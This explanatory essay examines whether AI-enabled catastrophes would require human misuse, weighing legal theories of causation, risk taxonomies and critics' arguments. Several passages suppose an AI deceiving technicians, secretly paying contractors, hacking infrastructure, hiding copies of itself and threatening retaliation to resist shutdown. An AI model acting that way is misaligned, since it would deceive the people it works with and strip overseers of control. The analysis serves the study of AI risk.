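# Would AI-enabled catastrophes require people to misuse weapons and dangerous materials?

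## What does it mean to say that a catastrophe needs a human decision?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text and software, and some, called AI agents, carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a code terminal or laboratory equipment. Some researchers fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills on the order of millions of people or cripples a large society. Many critics answer that software cannot kill on that scale by itself, because someone must handle the pathogen, fire the weapon or open the valve. They conclude that the danger lies in human decisions. Others reply that an AI could trick people into acting, pay them to act, work through computer networks, or use robots and automated laboratories.

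Much of the disagreement turns on the word "needs". Someone who holds that an AI-enabled catastrophe needs people may have any of these claims in mind:

- The intent claim: it needs a person who means to do the harm.
- The hands claim: it needs at least one person to carry out a physical step, knowingly or not.
- The upstream claim: it needs some earlier human choice, such as building, connecting or authorising a system, that made the harm possible.

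The intent claim and the hands claim are independent. A malicious person could direct robots to cause harm without anyone physically handling anything, and a technician who meant no harm could open a valve because an AI lied about what was behind it. A demonstration that an AI can deceive technicians would therefore count heavily against the intent claim but would not affect the hands claim.

Both claims are also about every case, so they are easier to refute than to prove. A long list of disasters that each involved someone who intended harm would not prove that every disaster must, but one realistic route to catastrophe without such a person would refute the intent claim. People can reasonably disagree about how realistic the route has to be, and the answer depends on the date, because the hands claim could be true of the robots of 2026 and false of the robots of 2040.

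Each of the two implies the upstream claim, but this shows little, because the upstream claim is true almost whatever happens. People build AI systems and the plants, laboratories and networks that an AI might use to cause harm. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) run into the same problem with a similar argument, which holds that human frailty (ignorance, recklessness, malice and so on) is a necessary condition of AI threatening humanity. They try a counterexample in which scattered researchers each do reasonable work, but the results turn out to be dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that combining the results without enough care was itself a human failing. That answer has some merit, but it works for any technological harm if one traces the decisions back far enough. The premise then becomes trivially true and gives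 no guidance about what to prevent.

The claim that a catastrophe needs an earlier human decision becomes informative when it specifies the decision. For example, "people must first give an AI control of weapons, and they would notice themselves doing it" is a substantive prediction that might be wrong, whereas "people must first build the AI" is true of any catastrophe an AI causes.

### One valve, five ways to open it

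Suppose a chemical plant stores a toxic gas near a city, and opening one valve at the wrong moment would release it. A single release would probably kill too few people to count as a catastrophe, but the example is simple enough to show what each claim covers.

In one version, a person who wants to kill people asks an AI for help and then opens the valve. In another, nobody wants deaths, but an AI agent that manages maintenance tells a technician that a full line is empty, and the technician opens the valve. The agent could also pay an outside contractor for a job that looks harmless but has the same effect, operate the valve itself over the plant's network, or have a robot under its control turn the wheel.

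| How the valve opens | Does anyone mean the harm? (intent claim) | Does a person do the physical step? (hands claim) | An earlier choice that made it possible (upstream claim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious person opens it with an AI's help | Yes | Yes | Offering the public an AI that gives such help |
| An AI deceives a technician | No | Yes | Letting the AI issue work orders |
| An AI pays a contractor | No | Yes | Giving the AI money to spend |
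| An AI operates it over a network | No | No | Connecting the valve to the network |
| A robot turns it | No | No | Putting the robot under the AI's control |

The technician and the contractor are unwitting helpers, meaning that they carry out a step without knowing the harmful end it serves. In both versions, and in the network and robot versions, the AI might be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not want. Or it might be doing an ordinary task, such as cutting storage costs, with no regard for people living downwind. The difference doesn't affect the intent claim, because no person intends the harm in either case.

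Any of these versions could also have a malicious person behind the AI. Someone would then intend the harm, but this wouldn't change whether human hands are needed to carry it out. The scenarios that critics and their opponents exchange can therefore involve misuse (a person knowingly using an AI system to do harm) even if robots do the physical work, and need not involve it just because a worker operates a valve.

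The hands column depends on which physical work counts. In the network version, an electrician at some point fitted the motor that lets the network move the valve. If that work counts, the hands claim still holds, but it becomes the same as the upstream claim. To keep the two claims distinct, the hands claim must cover only physical steps that are part of the release itself, not the ordinary building and running of the plant.

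The contractor may half suspect that something is wrong and take the money anyway. That would be reckless, and a more careful person might have prevented the catastrophe, but he still would not intend to kill anybody. The intent claim fails in his case too, unless its defenders count not asking questions as intent.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI risk mostly classify it differently, by what went wrong, and the usual categories are misuse and accident. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) describe misuse as people using AI unethically, with malice as the clearest case, and accident as an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. They object that both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain. They therefore add structural risk, which covers the ways a technology can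 change people's circumstances so that even competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to make dangerous choices.

Their historical illustration is the European railway system before the First World War. According to a prominent interpretation that historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the war's outbreak and scope. The trains worked, and nobody misused them. In the AI counterpart, better data processing lets one nuclear power track another's missiles and submarines. A government that fears losing its deterrent might then strike first in a crisis, even though its motives are defensive and no AI takes part in the fighting.

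This example also shows why the intent claim differs slightly from the claim that every AI-enabled catastrophe involves misuse. The government that strikes first intends to kill, but it has not used an AI system to do so.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest distinguishing their categories of risk by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. In a case of misuse, changing a malicious person's motives or access could greatly reduce the danger. In an accident, the relevant change would be a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. If the risk is structural, changing any one agent leaves it about the same.

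Real cases are harder to classify. When a self-driving Uber car was involved in a fatal crash in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, which would make the crash an accident. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The crash could therefore be classified as a machine's failure to stop, a reckless decision by people who wished nobody any harm, or a result of the commercial pressure on those people.

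Negligence in general is hard to classify under this scheme. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter reads the original post as saying that negligent but unintended disasters could account for much of the existential risk, maybe most of it, and places them between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, responds that calling something an accident doesn't rule out blame, since the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX were accidents and people blame Boeing for them. He thinks "structural" is the term that implies nobody is to blame. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats structural risk as overlapping with both accident and misuse.

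Authors also use the same words for different things. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin applies "misuse" to any existential catastrophe that comes mainly from human decisions, including wars, stable totalitarian rule and the slow decay of institutions. He uses "accident" for, among other things, a takeover by a power-seeking AI, even though the AI would be acting on purpose. He draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers divided probability among several scenarios of AI disaster. Going by medians, they gave about 40% to war, misuse and "other" combined, and most of that fits Martin's broad sense of misuse. The share would be smaller if misuse meant only a person knowingly using an AI to do harm. People who define misuse differently could therefore agree on every number in such a survey and still disagree about whether misuse is the main danger.

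Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use four categories, and one advantage of theirs is that a hostile AI no longer has to pass as an accident:

- malicious use, where people intentionally cause harm with AI;
- the AI race, where competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them;
- organisational risks, where complex systems and poor safety culture lead to accidents;
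- rogue AIs, where the trouble comes from the AI's own goals and people cannot control it.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" divides the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and describes their causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal, respectively. These categories overlap a fair amount. Malicious use includes people deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents, but after the release the harm would come from the agents' own behaviour. When someone steals a model and misuses it, an organisational failure has led to malicious use. The paper also discusses under malicious use a research team that publishes a model with biological capabilities in the hope of saving lives. That team has no malice, although someone who later repurposes the model might.

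The categories have a more basic limitation: they sort catastrophes by what went wrong, which is a separate question from whether a person must do the physical work. At the chemical plant, the version with the malicious person belongs under malicious use, and the other four could all go under rogue AIs. Yet the plant's owner would need a different precaution against each of those four: a second check on work orders, limits on what the agent can buy, a valve with no network connection, and a robot that cannot enter that part of the site.

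### Necessary conditions and responsible causes

"People cause AI disasters" can mean that these disasters can't happen unless people do something, or that people are to blame for them. Lawyers have long distinguished these two claims. *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the usual starting point in English-speaking countries, the but-for test. Under this test, the defendant's act was a necessary condition of the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it.

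The upstream claim is a but-for claim, and the trouble with such claims is that too many events satisfy them. Moore remarks that Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may well be a necessary condition of somebody's reading Moore's essay. Tony Honoré gives another example in *Causation in the Law* (2005), an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the same subject. A doctor negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child conceived as a result grows up and murders someone. The murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, but nobody would hold the doctor responsible for it.

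Honoré and H. L. A. Hart worked out a narrower idea in their book *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. Moore sets it out in steps:

1. A cause must at least be a necessary condition of the harm (or, in a refined version, a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for it).
2. Most necessary conditions are mere background. Only free, informed, voluntary human acts and abnormal coincidences qualify as causes.
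3. An act of this sort causes the harm only if no later act or coincidence of the same sort comes in between.

Moore gives the example of a man who sets a bomb against a prison wall, lights the fuse and leaves. The fuse goes out. A stranger relights it to enjoy the explosion, which kills a guard. Under the standard doctrine, the man who planted the bomb did not legally cause the death, although the guard would have lived without the bomb.

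British judges applied the principle in *R v Kennedy*, which the legal blog post *Causing trouble* (2007) reproduces in part. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quoted Hart and Honoré's sentence on the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" and held that the dead man's own choice broke the chain of causation between Kennedy's act and the death. The judges also listed situations in which the law does not treat a person's act as free, including deception and mistake. Honoré finds the same distinction in ordinary speech, where people naturally say that someone who deceives or coerces another has caused what the other then does, but do not say this of someone who merely gave advice.

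In the first version of the plant example, the malicious person knows what the valve does and opens it for that reason. He might have failed without the AI, which would make its help a necessary condition of the deaths, but on Hart and Honoré's view he is the responsible cause. Critics who say that people are the danger are right about this case. The roles are reversed in the version with the deceived technician. His action was necessary, but he was not the responsible cause because he didn't know what he was doing. A person had to open the valve in both versions, but only the first version supports the claim that the danger lies in human decisions.

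The contractor's case is mostly like the technician's. Under Moore's conditions, a second person breaks the causal chain only by acting independently of any motive the first person supplied, and with great culpability, usually intention. A contractor who comes because someone paid him, and who thinks the job is routine, meets neither condition.

Deception excuses a decision only up to a point, and a recent English case shows fairly exactly where that point is. In 2019 a jury convicted Benjamin Field of murdering Peter Farquhar, who had died after taking whisky and a prescribed sedative. Field denied that he intended to kill. The prosecution argued that Farquhar's decision to drink was uninformed because he did not know that Field wanted him dead. In *Benjamin Field And The King* (2026), the Court of Appeal rejected this argument and quashed the conviction, reasoning that a secret intention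 did not change the act of drinking whisky. The UK Supreme Court (2026) then considered whether the Court of Appeal had understood *Kennedy* correctly and whether to revisit that case. The justices agreed that there should be a retrial. In LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*, Lord Leggatt gives as the reason that the effects of alcohol do not depend on the intention of the person who pours it.

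At the original trial, according to The Justice Gap's *Ben Field granted retrial for Maids Moreton murder conviction*, the defence had distinguished deception about the nature of an act from deception about the intention behind it. The distinction splits the contractor version in two. A contractor who believes that the tank holds water does not know what he is doing. A contractor who knows that it holds poison, knows that the city is downwind, and merely has no idea why his client wants it open knows perfectly well. His act looks free and informed, and he is much closer to the malicious person than to the technician. (This is an analogy. Field's case concerned a man who drank something himself, and courts might treat a worker who harms strangers differently.)

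If we do trace the cause back past an unwitting helper, it is unclear where to stop. Honoré notes that modern law attaches responsibility only to human beings and to bodies such as companies and states, which leaves out AIs. A court could look further back for a careless developer or plant owner, or it could hold somebody liable for the risk without finding that they caused the harm, as courts already do with the owners of dangerous dogs. It could also find nobody responsible. Dozens of human choices might then have been necessary for the disaster without any person being its cause in Hart and Honoré's sense.

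Some critics of their account find its tests too vague to settle hard cases, and others see no good reason why a rule for explaining events should also distribute blame. Honoré mentions an alternative, which he associates with Richard Posner, that places responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. This approach seems more useful for stopping the next release, because an owner who could have disconnected the valve for little money matters a great deal to prevention, even if a murderer deserves all the blame.

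### Catastrophe and extinction

How much an AI would need from people also depends on the size of the disaster, but the terms for size are used especially loosely. Swoboda and colleagues find that both critics and people worried about AI risk use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They propose reserving "existential risk" for human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues use it more broadly, for any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia.

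Martin rates how plausible each type of disaster is separately from its severity, meaning how likely it would be to end in existential catastrophe, and the two ratings can differ widely. He rates decay, which includes cascading infrastructure failure, as highly plausible but only low to moderate in severity. He rates war as moderately plausible and high in severity. He says the ratings rest on his intuition, so the exact values should not be given much weight.

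The distinction between extinction and catastrophe matters because an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other. Suppose an AI would have to keep some people alive to run the power stations. That may be a good argument against extinction, but it is almost no reason to rule out a catastrophe that kills ten million, which would leave billions of people, plenty of them able to run power stations. Conversely, evidence that an AI could help someone kill millions does not show that anything could kill the last survivors on remote islands. The claim about intent changes too, since presumably far fewer people want everyone dead, including themselves, than want to kill a great many of their enemies.

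## Why do some researchers hold that people are the main danger?

AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* summarizes the standard case for fearing advanced AI. The argument is that developers don't know how to give a powerful system the goals they want, so it will probably end up with other ones, and a set of such systems could take control of the future from humans. Many critics dispute the last step. They accept that a machine might be extremely clever and have bad goals, but think it would have no control over the weapons and materials that kill people.

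Their reasoning fits into five steps:

1. Killing on a massive scale takes weapons, dangerous materials or physical infrastructure.
2. People control all of these.
3. An AI cannot reach them unless a person decides to use them or to hand them over.
4. Human decisions are therefore the main route to catastrophe.
5. Effort should therefore go to preventing human misuse before it goes to misaligned AI.

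This argument combines several critics' views, and probably no single critic would agree with all of it. It also doesn't depend on two other common reasons for calm, one of which concerns motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015, in a passage that Scientific American reprints, that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replied that no serious expert fears an evil machine, and that the worry is about machines whose goals differ from ours.

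The other reason, which the philosopher Michael Huemer gives in *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* (Fake Nous), is the field's record of exaggerated predictions. For example, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell claimed in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the reigning champion, but not until 1997. Someone who expects AI to become very capable and to have bad goals could still accept all five steps.

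### What AI needs from people

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by three AI researchers at universities in Montreal and one at Google, gives the fullest defence of the claim that AI can do little without people. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence, an AI that is better than people at almost any cognitive task, and ask how it could cause human extinction. They say that, in the past, one species has wiped out another by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its environment.

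AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. Before an AI could do without people, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data centre construction, cable-laying and the logistics that connect them. Until then, Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to recognise that it depends on people and to preserve them, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. An AI can't hunt people, though it could kill large numbers if it had autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction. Its effect on the environment depends on how many data centres people decide to build.

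Richards and colleagues argue that before an AI could threaten everyone, people would have to automate the economy or give machines control of weapons. They call these stages checkpoints, at which people could notice what was happening and stop. They expect full automation to take a long time, since robotics advances more slowly than software, which anyone can copy almost instantly.

The comparison with plants offers limited reassurance. People need oxygen but still clear forests, because they depend on plants in general and not on any particular forest. An AI could likewise need some people without needing most of them. The argument also applies only to an AI that can recognise its dependence and plan far enough ahead to act on it. A badly designed system could destroy the people who maintain it without representing its dependence on them.

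Richards and colleagues accept that AI could accidentally kill potentially millions of people, for instance if a state built it into an autonomous nuclear strike system and it behaved unexpectedly. They think flawed systems are more likely to do this than brilliant ones, and compare them to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs whenever certain programmed conditions hold. So they reject the intent claim, at least for catastrophes short of extinction. They defend a specific version of the upstream claim, which is that someone must first decide to put a machine in charge of the weapons, and people could refuse to do that.

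They respond less convincingly to the objection that an AI could manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They answer that society should handle this as it handles phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), with training and protective software. But an operator who falls for a trick hasn't decided to hand anything over, so if such tricks work, step 3 is false as it stands. Nor is the record of defending against phishing reassuring. One commenter on an Understanding AI essay asked whether large organisations had really proved exceptional at resisting it. Organisations can also survive many successful phishing attacks, while a single successful deception at a weapons facility might be catastrophic.

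### A trillion dollars and no factory

The journalist Timothy B. Lee reaches a similar conclusion from the difficulty of making things. In his November 2023 Understanding AI essay, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he objects to treating the world as a giant game of chess. A chess program can improve by calculating further ahead because it has perfect information and simple rules, but inventors have to try things out. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament, and more thought could not have spared him all of those tests.

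Lee mainly argues against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that designs microscopic machines, manufactures them covertly and has them emerge worldwide at a set time. Lee isn't sure that such machines are physically possible. If they are, he expects that building them would take years of trial and error and equipment as complex as the machines that make the most advanced chips. He thinks the AI would need a lot of human help, and that people won't help unless they understand what they are being asked to do and why. Much of the relevant knowledge is also scattered. For example, militaries and defence contractors know how to manufacture weapons and are unlikely to tell a rogue AI.

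When Lee raised the problem of trial and error in an interview, Bostrom agreed that it was a challenge but suggested that a cleverer designer could avoid some of it. The designer could choose, from a great many possible structures, one that works even if some measurements are slightly off, the way Lego bricks click into place.

Readers had much the same argument in the comments. Lee explained that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket quickly, but that somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader replied that engineers build skyscrapers with entirely new designs without going through a series of failed prototypes, because they already have good models and data. The reader added that an AI could still run tests, as long as it finished them before people could respond.

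Both sides seem right about different technologies. Builders have a long record of how steel and concrete behave, but nobody has a similar record for microscopic factories. The need for trial and error is therefore a serious obstacle to inventing a new weapon, but much less of one to using an existing weapon, because people have already done the experiments.

Lee also discusses a cruder route. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argues that AIs would not need to be superintelligent to defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using just the internet. Lee answered him in the comments on an earlier Understanding AI essay. Suppose the AIs have a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and want an army:

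- A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities will want to meet the chief executive.
- The workers will figure out what they are building, and some of them will tell the government.
- A remote island has no inspectors, but it may have no port or airport either, and a government would probably notice the deliveries.
- Small secret workshops could produce plenty of small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

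This seems to me a good argument against an AI raising an army in secret, but it doesn't apply well to smaller projects. Releasing a pathogen or disabling a power grid takes far less equipment than conquering the world, so officials would have less to notice, and either might be enough for a catastrophe. Other commenters suggested that an AI could earn money through remote work and hire people with it, or blackmail somebody whose email it had hacked. Lee's assumption about human cooperation looks most doubtful here, because the helpers in either plan wouldn't need to know its purpose.

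One commenter's example raises a problem for the claim that people control the infrastructure. The commenter says that workers in a large Amazon warehouse mostly take items off shelves and pack them as a machine directs. An AI that took over the software could send goods anywhere without the staff knowing. Amazon's managers own the warehouse and could close it, but they don't approve each parcel. "Control" could therefore mean either that people could stop the infrastructure if they noticed a problem, or that nothing happens without their approval. Step 3 depends on something close to the second, stronger meaning.

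### From human decisions to human misuse

If the first three steps are nevertheless true, every catastrophe involves a person who either uses something dangerous or hands it over to an AI. Someone who uses it to kill with an AI's help is clearly misusing it, but someone who hands it over might just want a faster early-warning system or a smaller wage bill. Step 4 covers both people, since both made decisions, but step 5 is only about misuse.

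Even if the critics are entirely right about physical access, the choice between policies remains open. To settle it, the argument needs a further premise, such as that malicious use is more likely than careless delegation, does more damage, or is easier to prevent. Steps 1 to 3 would naturally lead to a rule against connecting AI to nuclear weapons, which has little to do with malicious users.

Critics who call people the main danger, rather than the only one, can accept that an AI might in rare cases reach weapons without a human decision. A single counterexample therefore wouldn't refute them. But they do need some estimate of how rare these cases are and how bad they would be, because an unlikely route could still account for most of the expected deaths if it led to much larger disasters.

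Richards and colleagues defend their priorities differently, by arguing that attention is limited. Governments can pass only so many laws, academics can study only so many problems, and people tend to worry about what others worry about. They think that making extinction from AI a global priority would draw attention from surveillance, biased systems and threats to jobs, whereas working on those known harms would not impair work on existential risk. They compare the argument for prioritising a very unlikely extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. They still want some research on existential risk to continue, and object only to ranking it with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

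Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of such a distraction. They cite an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of existential risk increased, and that ethics organisations still received funding. They also note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This evidence counts against the view that AI ethics and existential risk compete strongly. It doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction, though, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs.

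AI could still pose an existential risk even if people are the main danger. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental problem is the power that artificial superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies, and that whether the system escapes control is secondary. He thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether because they find a rogue AI implausible. On his view, someone could accept most of the critics' account of how catastrophes happen and remain just as worried.

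### The argument from human frailty

Most statements of the critics' position are in interviews and opinion pieces, so Swoboda and colleagues try to write the arguments out properly. They are explicit that they are reconstructing a line of thought and not attributing every premise to a particular person. Their Argument from Human Frailty goes like this:

1. Human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing an existential risk.
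2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. So people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
4. There are good reasons to reduce those kinds of frailty anyway.
5. If all this is true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend significant resources on those scenarios. "Frailty" here includes a designer having too little foresight, a user trusting a system too much or using it maliciously, and a regulator serving partisan interests. One expert whose remarks went into the reconstruction blames many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

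The argument is broader than step 5 of the critics' case because it supports work on carelessness and bad regulation as well as malice. This makes it more plausible in one respect, but it also leads to the dilemma that Swoboda and colleagues raise about its first premise.

The premise that disasters depend on human frailty is trivial if every decision that contributes to a disaster counts as frailty. A narrower definition allows counterexamples. Competent engineers might connect a valve at a chemical plant to the network for good reasons and after a careful review, and an AI agent could still open it and cause a disaster.

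The same dilemma applies to "hand them over" in step 3. If connecting a valve to a network that an AI might someday enter counts as handing it over, the step is nearly trivial. If handing it over requires knowingly giving an AI authority to open it, successful hacking and deception are counterexamples.

A defender could make the claim testable by choosing a definition in advance. They might say, for example, that every realistic route to catastrophe includes a decision that a competent safety reviewer would have flagged at the time. People could test this by giving reviewers plans for real systems before an independent team tries to break them. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that somebody has to study how advanced AI might go wrong to know which decisions a reviewer should flag. That study would probably include the takeover scenarios that, according to the argument, people should neglect.

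They also object that there may be only one chance to get a superintelligence right, whereas people can learn from accidents with most technologies. And people may not be able to overcome their frailties well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's leading researchers, give wildly different assessments of the danger, so at least one camp of experts must be badly wrong. The difficulty of judging the risk might itself be a human frailty that nobody knows how to fix. The disagreement is a fair reason to doubt that better training and regulation would be enough, but it isn't much evidence that the takeover scenarios are likely, since the mistaken experts could be the worried ones.

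### Checkpoints before and after superintelligence

The second relevant argument in Swoboda and colleagues' paper, the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, is closer to what Richards and colleagues say. Its first premise is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several checkpoints. The second lists them:

- building the superintelligence at all;
- giving up control over the resources it needs;
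- developing a fully automated economy;
- granting it access to weapons of mass destruction or the means of biological warfare;
- failing to shut it down once it becomes threatening.

The third premise is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they encounter. On this argument, they can therefore prevent the disaster by deciding well.

Pinker focuses on the first checkpoint. In *Enlightenment Now*, he imagines a Doomsday Computer that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamperproof", and his solution is "don't build one". The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt relied on the last checkpoint. In 2016 he suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although Swoboda and colleagues note that he was more concerned about malicious use than superintelligence.

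Pinker's advice not to build a Doomsday Computer is hard to fault if somebody proposes the whole machine at once, but its properties could arrive separately, for ordinary reasons, without anyone deciding to build one. Customers want a service that is always on, security teams want it to be hard to tamper with, and clients connect it to more and more of their systems to save money. The system wouldn't have to be malevolent either, if its goals differed from what people want.

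Swoboda and colleagues separate this checkpoint from the other four, which they place after the arrival of superintelligence. They regard the earlier one as more promising, but it depends on people recognising that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperating to forbid it. Recognising the danger is difficult because AI systems have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict, and because methods for inspecting a model's inner workings can give plausible but misleading results. Swoboda and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 as evidence against cooperation. It called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and no frontier laboratory joined. But the letter was only a request, so it is better evidence about voluntary restraint under competition than about what governments could enforce.

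They are much more dismissive of the later checkpoints. They argue that a superintelligence could make money by trading on financial markets, influence the public with persuasive content and impersonations, and break into infrastructure and military networks through software flaws nobody else knows about. It wouldn't need anyone to give it access to weapons. It could also foresee an attempted shutdown, place copies of itself elsewhere and threaten to retaliate.

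Swoboda and colleagues start from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. They infer that it would probably find ways to acquire resources without human help. I think this inference is too quick. Richards and colleagues grant the superior cognition but dispute whether it would give an AI control of physical things, and defining the AI as extremely good at planning and persuasion doesn't settle that dispute.

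Each reply seems to have limits when considered separately. Trading profits would provide money, but Lee's hypothetical AIs already had a trillion dollars, and the difficulty was using it without being noticed. An AI could use unknown software flaws to enter many networks, but not a facility with no outside connection, unless somebody carried something in. Copies of an AI need suitable computers to run on, and whether the AI could secretly get and keep access to them depends on how well people monitor those computers.

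The best reply applies even to a fairly mediocre AI. Swoboda and colleagues observe that shutting down an AI could cause widespread disruption if it had become deeply integrated into power grids, finance and communications. People might see that it was misbehaving but hesitate to shut it down because hospitals depended on it. Swoboda and colleagues imagine a superintelligence integrating itself into these systems, but ordinary companies could integrate an AI into them over ten or twenty years.

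People can also act on the later checkpoints early. Governments can decide now whether to let AI into the chain of command for nuclear weapons, and Richards and colleagues expect nearly everyone to agree that they shouldn't. People can make this decision before a superintelligence exists, so they don't have to outwit one, and keeping AI out also protects them from unintelligent systems. But they could also give control away before then. In the discussion under Lee's earlier essay, one commenter recommends keeping AI out of weapons and key infrastructure instead of trying to prevent hostile AI, but admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do it. Another objects that keeping AI and robots out of physical work would mean giving up a lot of productivity.

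Many possible systems fall between those of 2023 and an AI that can outwit everyone. An agent might be better at hacking than most specialists but poor at keeping up a long deception, or persuasive but unable to hide its copies. Neither side says much about these cases, where the answer depends on which abilities the system has and which safeguards are in place.

### Which premises are open to evidence

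Evidence bears on all five steps, but it bears on them to different degrees:

- **Mass killing takes weapons, dangerous materials or infrastructure.** This is close to true by definition, because people die of physical causes. The open question is how much damage someone could do through networks alone, by interrupting power, payments or hospital services. Past cyberattacks and long power cuts are relevant here. Martin singles out cyberattacks, along with biological weapons, as a near-term concern partly because so much of the work is software.
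- **People control these things.** The answer will differ between a missile, a laboratory and a water plant. One would want to know which of them act on a software command without a person's approval, which have outside connections, and how quickly the staff could take over by hand.
- **An AI cannot reach them without a person's decision to use them or hand them over.** This is the most exposed step. Cases of AI agents entering systems that nobody opened to them would count against it, as would experiments in which people unwittingly do harmful work for an AI, or robots that can do the work themselves. Repeated failures by capable agents in realistic tests would support it, though only for systems of about that ability.
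- **Human decisions are the main route.** This is a comparison of likelihoods. Controlled studies can measure how much AI helps people who want to do harm, and the record of attacks gives some idea of how many have tried and what stopped them. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so that half of the comparison has to rest on smaller incidents and forecasts.
- **Misuse should come first.** Evidence can show how much each precaution costs and which dangers it reduces. A lock on a pathogen store, for example, might stop both a terrorist and a technician acting on an AI's false instructions, in which case nobody has to rank the two dangers before paying for it. Where precautions do compete, the choice also depends on how much worse one thinks extinction would be than a catastrophe that leaves most people alive, and no experiment will answer that.

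## What would an AI need from people to cause the worst disasters?

Extinction would be harder for an AI to bring about than any smaller disaster, so it is a useful test of how much an AI would need from people. Much of the recent public argument has also been about extinction. In September 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic said there was some chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that experts generally worry that people could turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

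RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the question more systematically. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they imagined an AI attempting to kill everyone and worked out whether it could succeed, not whether any AI would try. They didn't count the collapse of society as success, however many people died in it.

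The study assumes a hostile AI, so its results are not evidence of how likely one is. Vermeer says forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, but his team doubted that such numbers help policymakers.

### Warheads, germs and greenhouse gases

The team was least worried about nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched every warhead, some people would probably survive. People live in too many places to target directly, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even explosions over the most flammable parts of the planet would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

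Other writers disagree about how bad the aftermath would be. Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, puts the chance of extinction from a full-scale war between the major powers below 1%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* predicts a famine that would kill most people. Part of the dispute is whether burning cities would lift enough soot into the atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter. A commenter on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, says researchers at Rutgers are highly concerned about this, while researchers at Los Alamos think the necessary firestorms are very unlikely to form. RAND's conclusion could hold even if a famine killed most people, since some would still be alive.

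A new arms race might produce weapons capable of causing human extinction. The Debrief quotes Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, as saying that today's weapons probably could not do so, but that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might, if it really wanted to.

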